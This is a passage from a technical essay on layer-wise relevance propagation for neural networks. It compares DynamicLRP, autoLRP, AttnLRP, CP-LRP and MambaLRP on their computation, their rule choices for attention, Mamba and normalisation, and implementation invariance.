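To divide the 3 units of relevance, the program needs both inputs to the addition, 4 and −1. It finds the −1 on one branch, at the block's last linear layer, which then has to wait for its share of the relevance. The other branch leads to the operation that produced $u$, but the program can't visit that operation until the block has sent its relevance there. The block can't send any until the 3 units are divided, which requires $u$. Lee and colleagues call this a Promise Deadlock, and every residual connection can cause one.

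They resolve it with a Pre-Promise, which lets the program visit an operation early to read its value. The link between the Pre-Promise and the waiting branch initially works in only one direction: values can go up, but relevance can't come down. In the example:

1. The program reads $u = 4$ through the Pre-Promise and passes it up to the addition.
2. The addition assigns 2.4 units to $u$ and 0.6 to the block. The 2.4 units stop at the one-way link.
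3. The block propagates its 0.6 units down to the operation that produced $u$, which has now heard from everything that used its result.
4. The program opens the link in the other direction, adds the 2.4 units to the 0.6, and propagates all 3 units further down.

If several branches reach the same operation, they all connect to one Pre-Promise, and the program adds their relevances before continuing. Each operation therefore passes on relevance exactly once. Two branches also never record the same operation in their chains, because both chains end where the branches meet.

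### Reusing the search

The searches take the same paths whenever the computation graph has the same structure, so DynamicLRP stores these paths after the first run. On later runs, it treats each path as a single step and executes the steps in a fixed order, without searching or checking for deadlocks. The work of traversing the graph then grows in proportion to the number of operations.

When a branch meets ordinary relevance that needs no Promise, the program ends the recorded path there and starts a new branch, which uses some extra memory. If it merged that relevance into the middle of the path instead, a later run that treated the path as one step would give wrong results.

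Caching should help most when a user explains many inputs of the same kind with one model. It might help less with a mixture-of-experts model, whose router can change the graph from one input to the next.

### Bounds on time and memory

For a graph with $n$ operations and $m$ edges, Lee and colleagues prove that the running time is

$$O\big((C_{\text{fwd}} + C_{\text{bwd}})(n + m)\big)$$

where $C_{\text{fwd}}$ and $C_{\text{bwd}}$ are the costs of the most expensive forward operation and the most expensive relevance rule. An ordinary forward and backward pass has a bound of the same form.

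The proof adds up the work of one forward pass, a traversal that prepares the graph without tensor arithmetic, one relevance propagation per operation, and the replay of forward operations to rebuild operands. Let $d(v)$ be the number of steps from a deferring operation $v$ to the stored values it needs, and let $\delta$ be the sum of $d(v)$ over all deferring operations. No two branches record the same operation, so $\delta$ is at most $n$ and the program replays each forward operation at most once. Replay therefore adds no more than about one extra forward pass.

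The paper states its bound on extra memory in two forms. One is $O(|V_P| \cdot S)$, where $|V_P|$ is the number of operations that can create Promises and $S$ is the size of the largest stored activation. The paper argues that each Promise holds a constant number of tensors, none larger than $S$. The other, $O(\delta \cdot S)$, counts search steps instead of Promises. For one fine-tuned model, $|V_P|$ is 847 and $\delta$ is 2,972. The first form matches the proof, because a branch records functions along its path and needs to keep only the rebuilt operand.

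The theorem gives only an upper limit on the overhead, so it doesn't support Lee and colleagues' description of the overhead as "provably minimal". A method with less overhead could still exist. The limit also holds only up to a constant factor, so a program that always took ten times as long as a backward pass would satisfy it.

### How many Promises real models need

Lee and colleagues counted the Promises in five computation graphs:

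| Model | Operations | Promises | Promises as share of operations | $\delta$ | $\delta$ per Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 90 | 32 | 35.6% | 32 | 1.0 |
| ViT-b-16 | 779 | 224 | 28.8% | 227 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,465 | 243 | 16.6% | 438 | 1.8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 5,713 | 798 | 14.0% | 980 | 1.2 |
| Flan-T5-large, fine-tuned | 10,897 | 847 | 7.8% | 2,972 | 3.5 |

The main text defines $\delta$ as the longest single search, but the numbers fit the sum used in the proof. VGG16 has a $\delta$ of 32 although none of its searches crosses an intermediate operation. If $\delta$ is that sum, the program usually finds a stored value at the next operation or the one after it.

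Residual connections account for only part of these counts. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and 48 residual additions, but 243 Promises. The 32 Promises in VGG16 are harder to explain, because VGG16 is a stack of 13 convolutional and three linear layers without residual connections.

The fine-tuned Flan-T5 contains LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices whose output the model adds to that of its existing layers. The adapters nearly double the number of operations but add only 6% more Promises, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the overhead scales well. However, $\delta$ triples, so the program searches and replays much more, even though it starts few additional searches.

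### Measured speed and memory

Lee and colleagues timed DynamicLRP on two image models. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and GradSHAP averages them over randomly chosen baselines.

| Model | Method | Items per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-b-16 | Gradient times input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| ViT-b-16 | GradSHAP | 3.32 | 8.6 GB |
| ViT-b-16 | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
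| ViT-b-16 | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG16 | Gradient size | 156.83 | 0.89 GB |
| VGG16 | SmoothGrad | 8.90 | 0.90 GB |
| VGG16 | Zennit | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

Compared with the hand-written rules, DynamicLRP was 62% faster on the vision transformer and 26% slower on VGG16. It used about two thirds more memory on both models. Integrated gradients needed more than 12 GB on the vision transformer and exceeded the GPU's memory, so Lee and colleagues couldn't measure its normal speed.

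DynamicLRP's speed advantage over AttnLRP may not hold with current software. AttnLRP ran at a tenth of the speed of gradient times input in this test, which suggests that Lee and colleagues used LXT's older version with explicit rules. The current version uses modified gradients and should run much closer to the speed of gradient times input. DynamicLRP is about six times slower than gradient times input on the vision transformer, and about seven times slower than a plain gradient on VGG16.

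The memory figures are also a little puzzling. Gradient times input needs only the ordinary backward pass, but it used more memory than DynamicLRP, which works on the same graph and stores additional tensors. The runs may have differed in batch size or another setting.

Lee and colleagues say that DynamicLRP remains efficient for models with a billion parameters. They applied it to a Llama model of that size, but their speed and memory tables cover only VGG16 and ViT-b-16, which each have fewer than 150 million parameters. Long texts and deep stacks of residual additions would test the Promise System harder than these image models do.

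### Saving the operands during the forward pass

autoLRP avoids the searches by keeping the operands. The user wraps the model's input before running the model, and autoLRP replaces a handful of operations with versions that save the values the relevance rules need. One backward pass then applies the rules.

autoLRP has to replace the operation itself because PyTorch's hooks for saved tensors wouldn't be enough. These hooks let a user change how the framework stores a value, but they run only when an operation saves a tensor, and an ordinary addition saves none.

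The graph stores references to tensors, not copies, so saving an operand takes almost no extra memory if another operation already keeps the same tensor. In RoBERTa-large, one term of each residual addition is also the input of a linear layer, which normally keeps it. The other term is the output of a block, which the framework would otherwise discard. For a text of 512 tokens, with 1,024 numbers per token and four bytes per number, each output takes about 2.1 MB. Saving these outputs for all 48 residual additions would take about 100 MB, compared with roughly 1.4 GB for the model's weights.

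autoLRP also writes out fused attention, which computes all of attention in one call, as separate operations. This can cost more than saving the operands of the additions. Fused attention avoids storing the full matrix of attention weights. For the same text, RoBERTa-large has 16 of these matrices per layer, which take about 400 MB in total. The cost isn't specific to autoLRP, however, because any program that applies separate rules to the softmax and the matrix products has to store these weights or recompute them.

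The choice between storing values and recomputing them also arises in training. *Current and New Activation Checkpointing Techniques in PyTorch* (PyTorch, 2025) describes tools that save fewer tensors and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which takes less memory but more computation. DynamicLRP makes a similar trade, but it can recompute only from values that the framework kept. A third option is to move saved tensors from the GPU to the computer's main memory. With a ResNet-152 and batches of 256 images, this reduced GPU memory use from 48 GB to 5 GB but made the run six times slower.

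The Promise System works on a graph PyTorch has already built, so the user doesn't have to set anything up before the model runs. However, it needs a complicated search, with nested records and special handling of deadlocks, and it may hold many rebuilt operands at once. Saving the operands during the forward pass instead makes the backward pass simpler, but every forward pass has to run through modified operations. autoLRP's documentation includes no speed or memory figures, and nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same model.

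Programs based on modified gradients, such as the current LXT, don't need the operands of an addition. In the earlier example, the operands are 3 and 1 and the relevance is 8. The sum is 4, so the modified gradient at the sum is $8/4 = 2$. An addition passes its gradient on unchanged, so both operands receive 2. Multiplying by their values would give $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $2 \times 1 = 2$, the same shares that DynamicLRP finds by deferring and searching. The program does this multiplication only at the inputs, whose values it already has.

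The shortcut reproduces the ordinary proportional rule. DynamicLRP's rule gives different shares when the terms have opposite signs, so it requires their values. Much of the Promise System's overhead therefore comes from DynamicLRP's addition rule, and an operation-level program that used the proportional rule could avoid it.

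## Whether the type of operation is enough to choose the rule

An operation-level program that has both factors of a product still needs a rule for dividing the relevance between them. The simplest program would use the same rule for every multiplication, which works badly if the best rule depends on what the multiplication does in the model. Mamba is a good test case because each of its blocks multiplies input-dependent values in both the state update and the output gate.

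### Mamba's state update and gate

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed MambaLRP's three special rules one at a time, so that relevance passed through the affected component as ordinary gradient times input. In a separate test, they replaced the equal split at the gate with a rule that holds the gate branch constant. The table gives perturbation scores for the 130M language model on SST-2 and for the image model Vim-S on ImageNet:

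| Version of MambaLRP | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No rule for SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| No rule for the gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate branch held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No rule for the state update | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Without the rule that holds the state parameters constant, the score falls by 71% on SST-2 and 97% on ImageNet. At the gate, however, holding a factor constant does worse than splitting relevance equally between the factors. It also does worse than using no gate rule, even though it conserves relevance and plain gradient times input doubles relevance.

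Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' explanation is that the equal split better preserves the direction of the gradient. For a gate $y = z_A z_B$, the gradient with respect to the block's input is

$$\nabla y = z_B \nabla z_A + z_A \nabla z_B$$

The equal split halves both terms, so the ratios between the entries of the input's gradient stay the same. Holding $z_B$ constant removes the second term, which contains the input's entire effect through the gate.

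These tests don't quite prove that a single rule can't work for both products. The test in the last row of the table replaced the state-update rule with gradient times input, and nobody seems to have tested an equal split there. That row's ImageNet score of 0.144 is also oddly low, since LRP with none of the three Mamba rules scored 2.548 on the same model in the main benchmark. Either the other two rules lower the score when the state-update rule is missing, or the benchmark's version of LRP handled the state update differently.

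Holding one factor constant in both places would lower MambaLRP's score by 20% on SST-2 and 24% on ImageNet. The loss is tolerable, because MambaLRP would still beat integrated gradients and both attention-based methods on these tasks. But neither the type of operation nor the order of the factors determines which factor to hold constant, since $ab$ and $ba$ are the same product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues could choose the gate branch only because they knew that the other branch carries information from distant tokens. An equal split doesn't require this knowledge, so it is the natural choice for a program that can identify only the multiplication.

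### An equal split in the state update

The following derivation uses only the rules, without measurements from any program, to show what an equal split would do in the state update.

Suppose the previous state is 2, the input is 3, $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$. The new state is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 4$. If it has 4 units of relevance, the addition sends 1 unit to the product $A h$ and 3 units to the product $B x$. The two rules then divide these amounts as follows:

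| Rule | Previous state | Input | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters held constant | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both rows add up to 4. The equal split assigns 2 units to the parameters, which might look like an advantage because MambaLRP assigns a token no relevance for controlling what the model retains.

The trouble comes from repetition. To reach a token from ten steps earlier, relevance has to pass through ten multiplications by $A_t$, and the equal split halves it at each one. If input $x_j$ contributes $c$ units to the state at step $T$, holding the parameters constant gives it $c$ units. The equal split gives it

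$$\frac{c}{2^{\,T-j+1}}$$

along the same path. Compared with the current token, a token from ten steps earlier loses a factor of 1,024. After about 150 steps, one unit of relevance has become too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

The rest of the relevance goes to the parameters, which the model computes from later tokens. For example, a model might store a passkey and then read filler text that leaves the state unchanged, so that $A_t = 1$ and nothing new enters. The equal split gives half the relevance to $A_t$ at the last filler token, a quarter to $A_t$ at the one before, and so on. The filler tokens thus receive relevance for leaving the passkey in the state. That is defensible as a description of the mechanism, but a user who wants to know where the answer came from would see the filler highlighted in the heatmap.

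Having several layers doesn't fix this. Relevance that reaches $A_t$ continues to token $t$ in the layer below, where it can move further back. In the passkey example, though, it moves back only one token per layer on average, ignoring the short convolution. Mamba-130M has 24 layers, so most of the relevance would stay within a few dozen tokens of the end.

This would rule out one of MambaLRP's main uses. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues asked Mamba-130M to summarise 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and looked at the ten most relevant tokens for each word it generated. Most were near the end of the text, but others were spread throughout it. When the model had to complete the year of an album's release, for example, MambaLRP highlighted much earlier dates in the text. With an equal split, the same analysis would suggest that the model had a short memory even if it had used much earlier tokens.

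This problem is less severe for the output gate because relevance passes through it at most once per block, however long the text is, and can also bypass it through the residual connection.

### Multiplications in normalisation layers

Normalisation is a problem for the equal split even in models without recurrence. Root-mean-square normalisation divides each entry of a vector by the root mean square of all entries, which is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal. For the vector $(1, 3)$, the root mean square is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the first output is about 0.45.

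Suppose this first output has 10 units of relevance and the second has none. Holding the divisor constant gives all 10 units to the first entry. An equal split gives 5 to the first entry and 5 to the divisor. If the divisor's 5 units are then divided in proportion to the squared entries, 1 and 9, the first entry receives another 0.5 and the second receives 4.5, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5.

The equal split conserves relevance here, but it gives the second share the wrong sign. The share is positive, even though the second entry makes the divisor larger and so makes the first output smaller. If the second entry were zero, the first output would rise from 0.45 to 1.41.

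AttnLRP relies on the equal split more than any other method discussed so far, but does not use it for normalisation. In a Llama layer, it splits relevance equally at the feed-forward gate and holds the divisor constant in the normalisation. Both steps are elementwise multiplications, often only a few operations apart.

The type of operation is a better guide for layers with fixed weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried every combination of the gamma rule and the basic rule (the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$) on three layers of each Vim-S block: the input projection, the convolution and the output projection. The best of the eight combinations used the gamma rule for the convolution and the basic rule for both projections, a choice that could have been made from the operation types alone. However, the two projections weren't equally sensitive to the rule. Using the basic rule for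 all three layers scored 4.684. Switching only the input projection to the gamma rule lowered the score to 4.599, and switching only the output projection lowered it to 4.336.

### The attention product in BERT

In attention, CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ in how they treat the product of the attention weights and the values. CP-LRP holds the weights constant, while AttnLRP gives them half the relevance and passes that half back through the softmax. In October 2025, You et al. compared the two on BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, using short texts from SST and long ones from IMDB.

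They correlated each method's attributions with the leave-one-out scores of single tokens. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement up to scale and a constant shift, and 0 means no linear relation. They also computed perturbation scores:

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, perturbation | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
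| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, holding the weights constant more than doubles the correlation, but AttnLRP has a slightly better perturbation score. On IMDB, the correlations are almost the same and CP-LRP has the better perturbation score. You et al. suggest that the correlation improves less on IMDB because features in longer texts are more correlated with one another.

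The first row gives a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the truth, because its ranking of the tokens gets a lower perturbation score than either LRP method on both datasets, and less than half their scores on IMDB. Part of that gap may come from the test, since You and colleagues removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 for the perturbation score but one at a time for the correlation.

The better rule also changes with the model. On IMDB reviews with LLaMA 2, Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP had a much better perturbation score than CP-LRP. The better rule can also differ between tests of the same architecture. On BERT base, AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP in the subject-verb test by Arras and colleagues, but CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out scores. On this evidence, correctly identifying the operation and the architecture is not enough to choose the attention rule.

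You et al. blame AttnLRP's weaker correlation mainly on the softmax. They argue that a softmax with equal inputs still produces positive weights, so LRP spreads relevance over inputs that did nothing. This argument doesn't describe AttnLRP's rule well, because the rule multiplies by the score, so a score of zero receives no relevance.

The other argument, that a linear approximation of the softmax fails when the scores are large but similar, seems stronger. In the earlier example, with scores of 1.1 and 0, AttnLRP assigned about −0.41 to the first score and 0 to the second. Raising the scores to 11.1 and 10 leaves the attention weights at 0.75 and 0.25 but changes the shares to about −4.2 and 3.75. The weights had only 2.5 units of relevance to pass on. Such large shares of opposite sign could easily outweigh the relevance of the values.

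However, the experiment can't confirm that the softmax is responsible, because CP-LRP differs from AttnLRP in two ways. It skips the softmax, and it gives the values all the relevance, whereas AttnLRP gives them half. A version that gave the values half and discarded the other half would help separate the two effects.

### Different rules at different depths

You and colleagues also mixed the two methods. They started with AttnLRP and switched to constant attention weights in one layer at a time, then in the first few layers, then in the last few. BERT base has 12 layers, numbered from the input. A selection of the results:

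| Layers with constant weights | SST, correlation | SST, perturbation | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–7 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 6.37 |
| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 6.72 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 3–12 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 6.74 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, some mixtures of the two methods beat either method alone. Constant weights in the last six layers give the highest correlation, and keeping AttnLRP in only the first two layers gives a much better perturbation score than using either method throughout. Layer 10 makes the largest difference of any single layer, raising the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32.

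You et al. conclude that constant weights help most in the middle and later layers. The IMDB correlations don't fit this conclusion. They are highest when the first seven to nine layers use constant weights, and switching only the last three layers to constant weights lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21. Yet those three layers account for nearly all of the improvement in the IMDB perturbation score. A developer who tuned the rules by depth would therefore choose different layers depending on which test they used.

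Some of these differences are probably noise. On SST, extending the constant weights from the first seven layers to the first eight lowers the perturbation score from 0.81 to 0.68, and adding the ninth raises it to 0.77. The gap of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on the same measure is smaller than either change. The gap in correlation, 0.52 against 0.22, is much harder to dismiss as noise.

If the effect of depth is real, neither a module-level rule for BERT attention nor an operation-level rule would capture it, because all 12 layers contain the same attention module.

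### Choosing a rule by context

Operation-level programs can use more than an operation's type to choose its rule. In autoLRP, functions called analyzers tag operations with facts about their role. The program first looks for a rule that matches one of these facts, and it uses the operation's name only if it finds none.

The rules are in a table that the user can edit. Presets switch to CP-LRP's or AttnLRP's treatment of attention, and another setting counts only positive contributions in convolutions and uses the epsilon rule elsewhere. Changing the attention rule takes one line of code, which doesn't have to mention BERT or Llama.

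One way to find the softmax weights is to trace each factor of a matrix product back through the graph. If a factor came from a softmax, with only reshaping and dropout in between, it holds attention weights. Writing this search requires knowing how attention works, but it only has to be written once. The same search then works for BERT, GPT-2, Llama and vision transformers, provided that the program can access the softmax as a separate operation, as autoLRP can.

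This is a good reply to the objection from Mamba's two products, at least in principle. The choice of rule there depends on the role of the multiplication, and the same roles recur across architectures. Gates are the best example, since an equal split worked better than a constant gate both in LLaMA 2's feed-forward blocks and at Mamba's output gate. One rule for gates could therefore serve both models, which is less work than a separate rule for each.

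The state update would need a separate analyzer. In Mamba, each step multiplies the running state by a factor that comes from an exponential, then adds to the result, and the next step multiplies that sum again. A program could search for this chain, but Mamba's optimised GPU code runs the whole update as one combined operation, so there are no separate multiplications to find. The search would probably also miss DeltaNet's update, which reads the old value under a key and subtracts part of it.

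A missed pattern would also be hard to notice. autoLRP reports an error if its table has no entry for an operation, but every multiplication matches an entry by name. An unrecognised state update would therefore get the default rule, and the user would get a heatmap with no warning. The documentation shows only one permitted rule, `proportional`, for a multiplication identified by name. Its examples include image classifiers, BERT and GPT-2 but no state-space model, so they don't show whether autoLRP can tell Mamba's two products apart.

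### How much knowledge of the architecture comes back

The computation graph shows, without extra information, whether a factor is a learned weight, because learned weights are end points of the graph. In Mamba's product $\Delta_t A$, for example, $A$ is a learned matrix. Splitting relevance equally between the two factors would send half of it to $A$, and no token would receive that half. A program can avoid this in any model by splitting relevance only between factors that depend on the input.

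Before an analyzer can recognise an attention weight, a normalisation divisor or a recurrent parameter and apply a suitable rule, a person has to know that the role exists, work out which rule suits it, and describe how it looks in the graph. These are largely the same steps as writing a module rule, but the result covers every model in which the pattern occurs. It may also match similar patterns that have a different role. For instance, a mixture-of-experts router also multiplies the experts' outputs by softmax weights, so an analyzer that searched only for softmax weights would treat attention and routing alike. If it applied CP-LRP's attention rule, it would also hold the router's weights constant, which lowered answer accuracy on Mixtral.

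Module-level libraries also use context. Zennit assigns rules to modules according to "their properties and context", so it can treat two layers of the same type differently. Zennit can inspect the modules that a programmer defined, while autoLRP can inspect the operations that ran, including those inside a module or between modules.

Other choices depend on test results, which can't be read from the graph. The DynamicLRP paper, for example, uses AttnLRP's attention rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa. Both models use softmax attention, so an analyzer would describe their attention in the same way. The program made it easy to apply either set of rules, but a person had to choose between them.

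You et al. suggest using larger units instead, treating a whole attention block as one step during propagation, much as some LRP software merges batch normalisation into the neighbouring convolution. This might avoid errors that build up when relevance passes through the matrix products and the softmax separately. An operation-level program could still find such blocks by their pattern, without relying on module names. But it would need a rule for the whole block, and someone would have to design that rule for attention.

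## Whether attributions depend on how a model's computation is written

A programmer can write the same calculation in several ways. For example, $(ab)c$ equals $a(bc)$, and running attention as one call instead of several leaves a model's output unchanged, apart from rounding. But such rewrites change the computation graph. Operation-level programs apply their rules to that graph, so they can produce two different heatmaps for the same model.

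### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input. Implementation invariance is the requirement that such networks always get identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that includes nothing about how the network is implemented. They also worry that attributions might depend on the random starting point of training, because a network with more parameters than it needs can reach the same function with different weights.

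Gradients meet the requirement because of the chain rule. If an input affects the output through an intermediate value, multiplying the derivatives of the two steps gives the derivative of the whole, regardless of which intermediate value the programmer chose. LRP replaces these derivatives with ratios of values, and multiplying those ratios doesn't in general give the right ratio for the whole. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for single numbers, but the ratios do cancel in that case, and the problem arises when an operation has several inputs.

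Their counterexample uses two small ReLU networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts of $f$ and $g$ differ only when $x_1 < 1$, and then both outputs are zero. For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1. If an LRP program ignores the constant −1 and divides all the relevance between the inputs, it assigns $x_1$ and $x_2$ relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$.

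If the constant absorbs its own share, however, both networks give 3 and −1. This is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$, which in a ReLU network is identical to gradient times input and so depends only on the function. LRP's problem with invariance therefore comes from rules that depart from the gradient. In a transformer, according to LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, AttnLRP needs to modify the gradient only at activation, attention and normalisation layers. These changes also make LRP work better than gradient times input on transformers.

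### The order of multiplication

You and colleagues show that the equal split breaks invariance with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the program computes $2 \times 3$ first, the last multiplication gives 12 units to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate result 6, which then gives 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it computes $3 \times 4$ first, the 2 gets 12 units and the others get 6. The table adds three other ways to attribute the same product:

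| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split, one product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The third row follows AttnLRP's rule, which gives each of $N$ factors $1/N$ of the relevance. Applying the two-factor version twice gives a different result. A program could fix this case by combining a chain of multiplications into one product before applying the rule. That doesn't work directly for ordinary attention, because the softmax comes between the two matrix products.

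You and colleagues therefore tested linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Its output is $QK^\top V$, and the code can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. They shrank MNIST images of handwritten digits to 14 by 14 pixels, treated each of the 196 pixels as a token, and trained a one-layer network that reached 85% accuracy. Two versions of the network shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The table gives average correlations:

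| Method | Between the two versions | With leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

A short calculation explains why the AttnLRP maps differ but stay similar. Each pixel affects the output through the queries, the keys and the values. Let $G_Q$, $G_K$ and $G_V$ be the gradient-times-input maps for these three paths. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the equal split gives

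$$(QK^\top)V:\ \tfrac14 G_Q + \tfrac14 G_K + \tfrac12 G_V, \qquad Q(K^\top V):\ \tfrac12 G_Q + \tfrac14 G_K + \tfrac14 G_V$$

The order of multiplication determines whether the queries or the values get the larger weight. Giving all the relevance to the values, as CP-LRP does, would produce $G_V$ in both cases. But an implementation has to identify which factor holds the values, because the second version never computes an attention matrix to hold constant.

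### Invariance without faithfulness

Integrated gradients pass the invariance test perfectly but correlate negatively with leave-one-out. This might be partly because You and colleagues divided each map by its sum, which reverses every sign if the sum is negative. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat invariance as evidence of faithfulness. Giving every pixel the same share of the output would also be invariant. Gradient times input is invariant too, and it had some of the worst perturbation scores on Mamba.

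Full invariance also has a price. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing about path methods, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Only these methods always satisfy implementation invariance together with three other properties:

- The shares add up to the change in the output.
- An input that the function doesn't use gets zero.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.

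An invariant version of LRP would have to lack one of these properties, as gradient times input lacks the first, or be a path method. Path methods typically take 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation.

One can also question the requirement itself. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that without it, attributions may carry information about the architecture, but that information might be useful to someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, note that propagation methods are sensitive to a network's structure by design, because they explain a prediction as messages passing through the network. This defence is reasonable when two networks have learned different intermediate steps, but much weaker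 when they differ only in which of two matrix products the code evaluates first, since training did not influence that choice.

### The order of addition

With the ordinary proportional rule, the order in which a program adds numbers makes no difference. DynamicLRP's rule divides relevance by absolute size, and for that rule the order matters. Take $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$, with 2 units of relevance:

| Calculation | 3 | −2 | 1 |
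|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, either order | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Absolute size, $(3 - 2) + 1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Absolute size, $3 + (-2 + 1)$ | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The number with the most relevance is 1 in the second row and 3 in the third. Sums of three terms are common. For example, BERT represents each input token as the sum of a word vector, a position vector and a vector for the sentence the token belongs to, and the programmer chooses the order in which to add them.

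The same rule can also give a linear layer different attributions when the layer is written out as separate operations. In the small network from the beginning, $z_1 = 6 - 2 = 4$ has 8 units of relevance. If the program computes $z_1$ with a matrix multiplication, the epsilon rule gives the inputs 12 and −4. If it computes the two products separately and then adds them, DynamicLRP's addition rule gives 6 and 2. Lee and colleagues' claim that the two levels are equivalent therefore fails for these two rules.

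### Fused attention and normalisation

Frameworks often offer a fused version of a common calculation, which runs many steps as one operation to save time and memory. DynamicLRP has rules for fused attention and normalisation, and also for the smaller operations that they combine. The same model can therefore be written either way, and its attributions will agree only if the rule for each fused operation matches the combined effect of the rules for the smaller ones.

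They could easily disagree. In the earlier attention example, the output had 5 units of relevance. A rule for fused attention that followed CP-LRP would give all 5 to the values, while AttnLRP's rules for the separate operations would give them 2.5. Lee and colleagues don't give a formula for their fused rule, so it's unclear whether DynamicLRP has this problem.

Normalisation carries a similar risk. A rule for the whole layer would normally treat the divisor as a constant. If the code writes the layer as separate operations and the program splits relevance equally between the factors of every product, the divisor receives half the relevance, as in the earlier example with the vector $(1, 3)$.

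Some rewrites of a computation don't change the attributions. For example, SiLU can run as one operation or as $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. Both factors depend only on $z$, so any rule that conserves relevance returns all of it to $z$ in either form.

### The Mamba code path

The gap between fused and written-out code is widest for Mamba, whose state update can run as one optimised GPU operation (a fused scan) or as a loop over the tokens. Lee and colleagues don't say which version they used to test Mamba-130m, but it was probably written out. Their graph has 3,421 operations in 24 layers, or about 140 per layer, whereas a fused scan would reduce each layer's state update to a single operation. Their list of rules also has no entry for a fused scan, though the list may be incomplete, since it also omits softplus, which Mamba normally uses to keep its step size positive.

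If the code was a simple loop, the test text had at most 47 tokens. The graph had 3,421 operations, and each token takes at least three per layer (multiplying the old state, adding the new input and reading out the result). The text was probably far shorter, because the loop also has to select each token's parameters. A longer text would produce a larger graph, so DynamicLRP couldn't reuse its stored search paths across texts of different lengths.

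How the code groups multiplications could also change the attributions. Suppose a token from ten steps earlier contributes $c$ units to the current state. In a loop, the repeated equal split described earlier leaves it with $c/2048$. A program could instead multiply the ten transitions together first and apply their product to the token's contribution. Parallel scans group steps in a similar way to make better use of a GPU. The relevance then passes through only two multiplications, so the token receives $c/4$, which is 512 times more, even though the model's output is the same.

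MambaLRP's rule gives the token $c$ in both cases, because the grouping doesn't matter once the parameters are constant.

### Rewriting models into a standard form

Developers of module-level LRP had the same problem with batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers. According to Zennit's documentation, LRP gives different attributions for a linear layer followed by batch normalisation than for the reverse order, so the model needs to be converted to a standard form. This conversion is called canonization.

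During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch. Afterwards both are fixed numbers, so the layer only rescales and shifts its input. A program can merge it into the linear layer before it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma + \epsilon}}\,w_L, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma + \epsilon}}\,(b_L - \mu) + b_{BN}$$

Here $w_L$ and $b_L$ belong to the linear layer, $w_{BN}$ and $b_{BN}$ are the learned scale and shift, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

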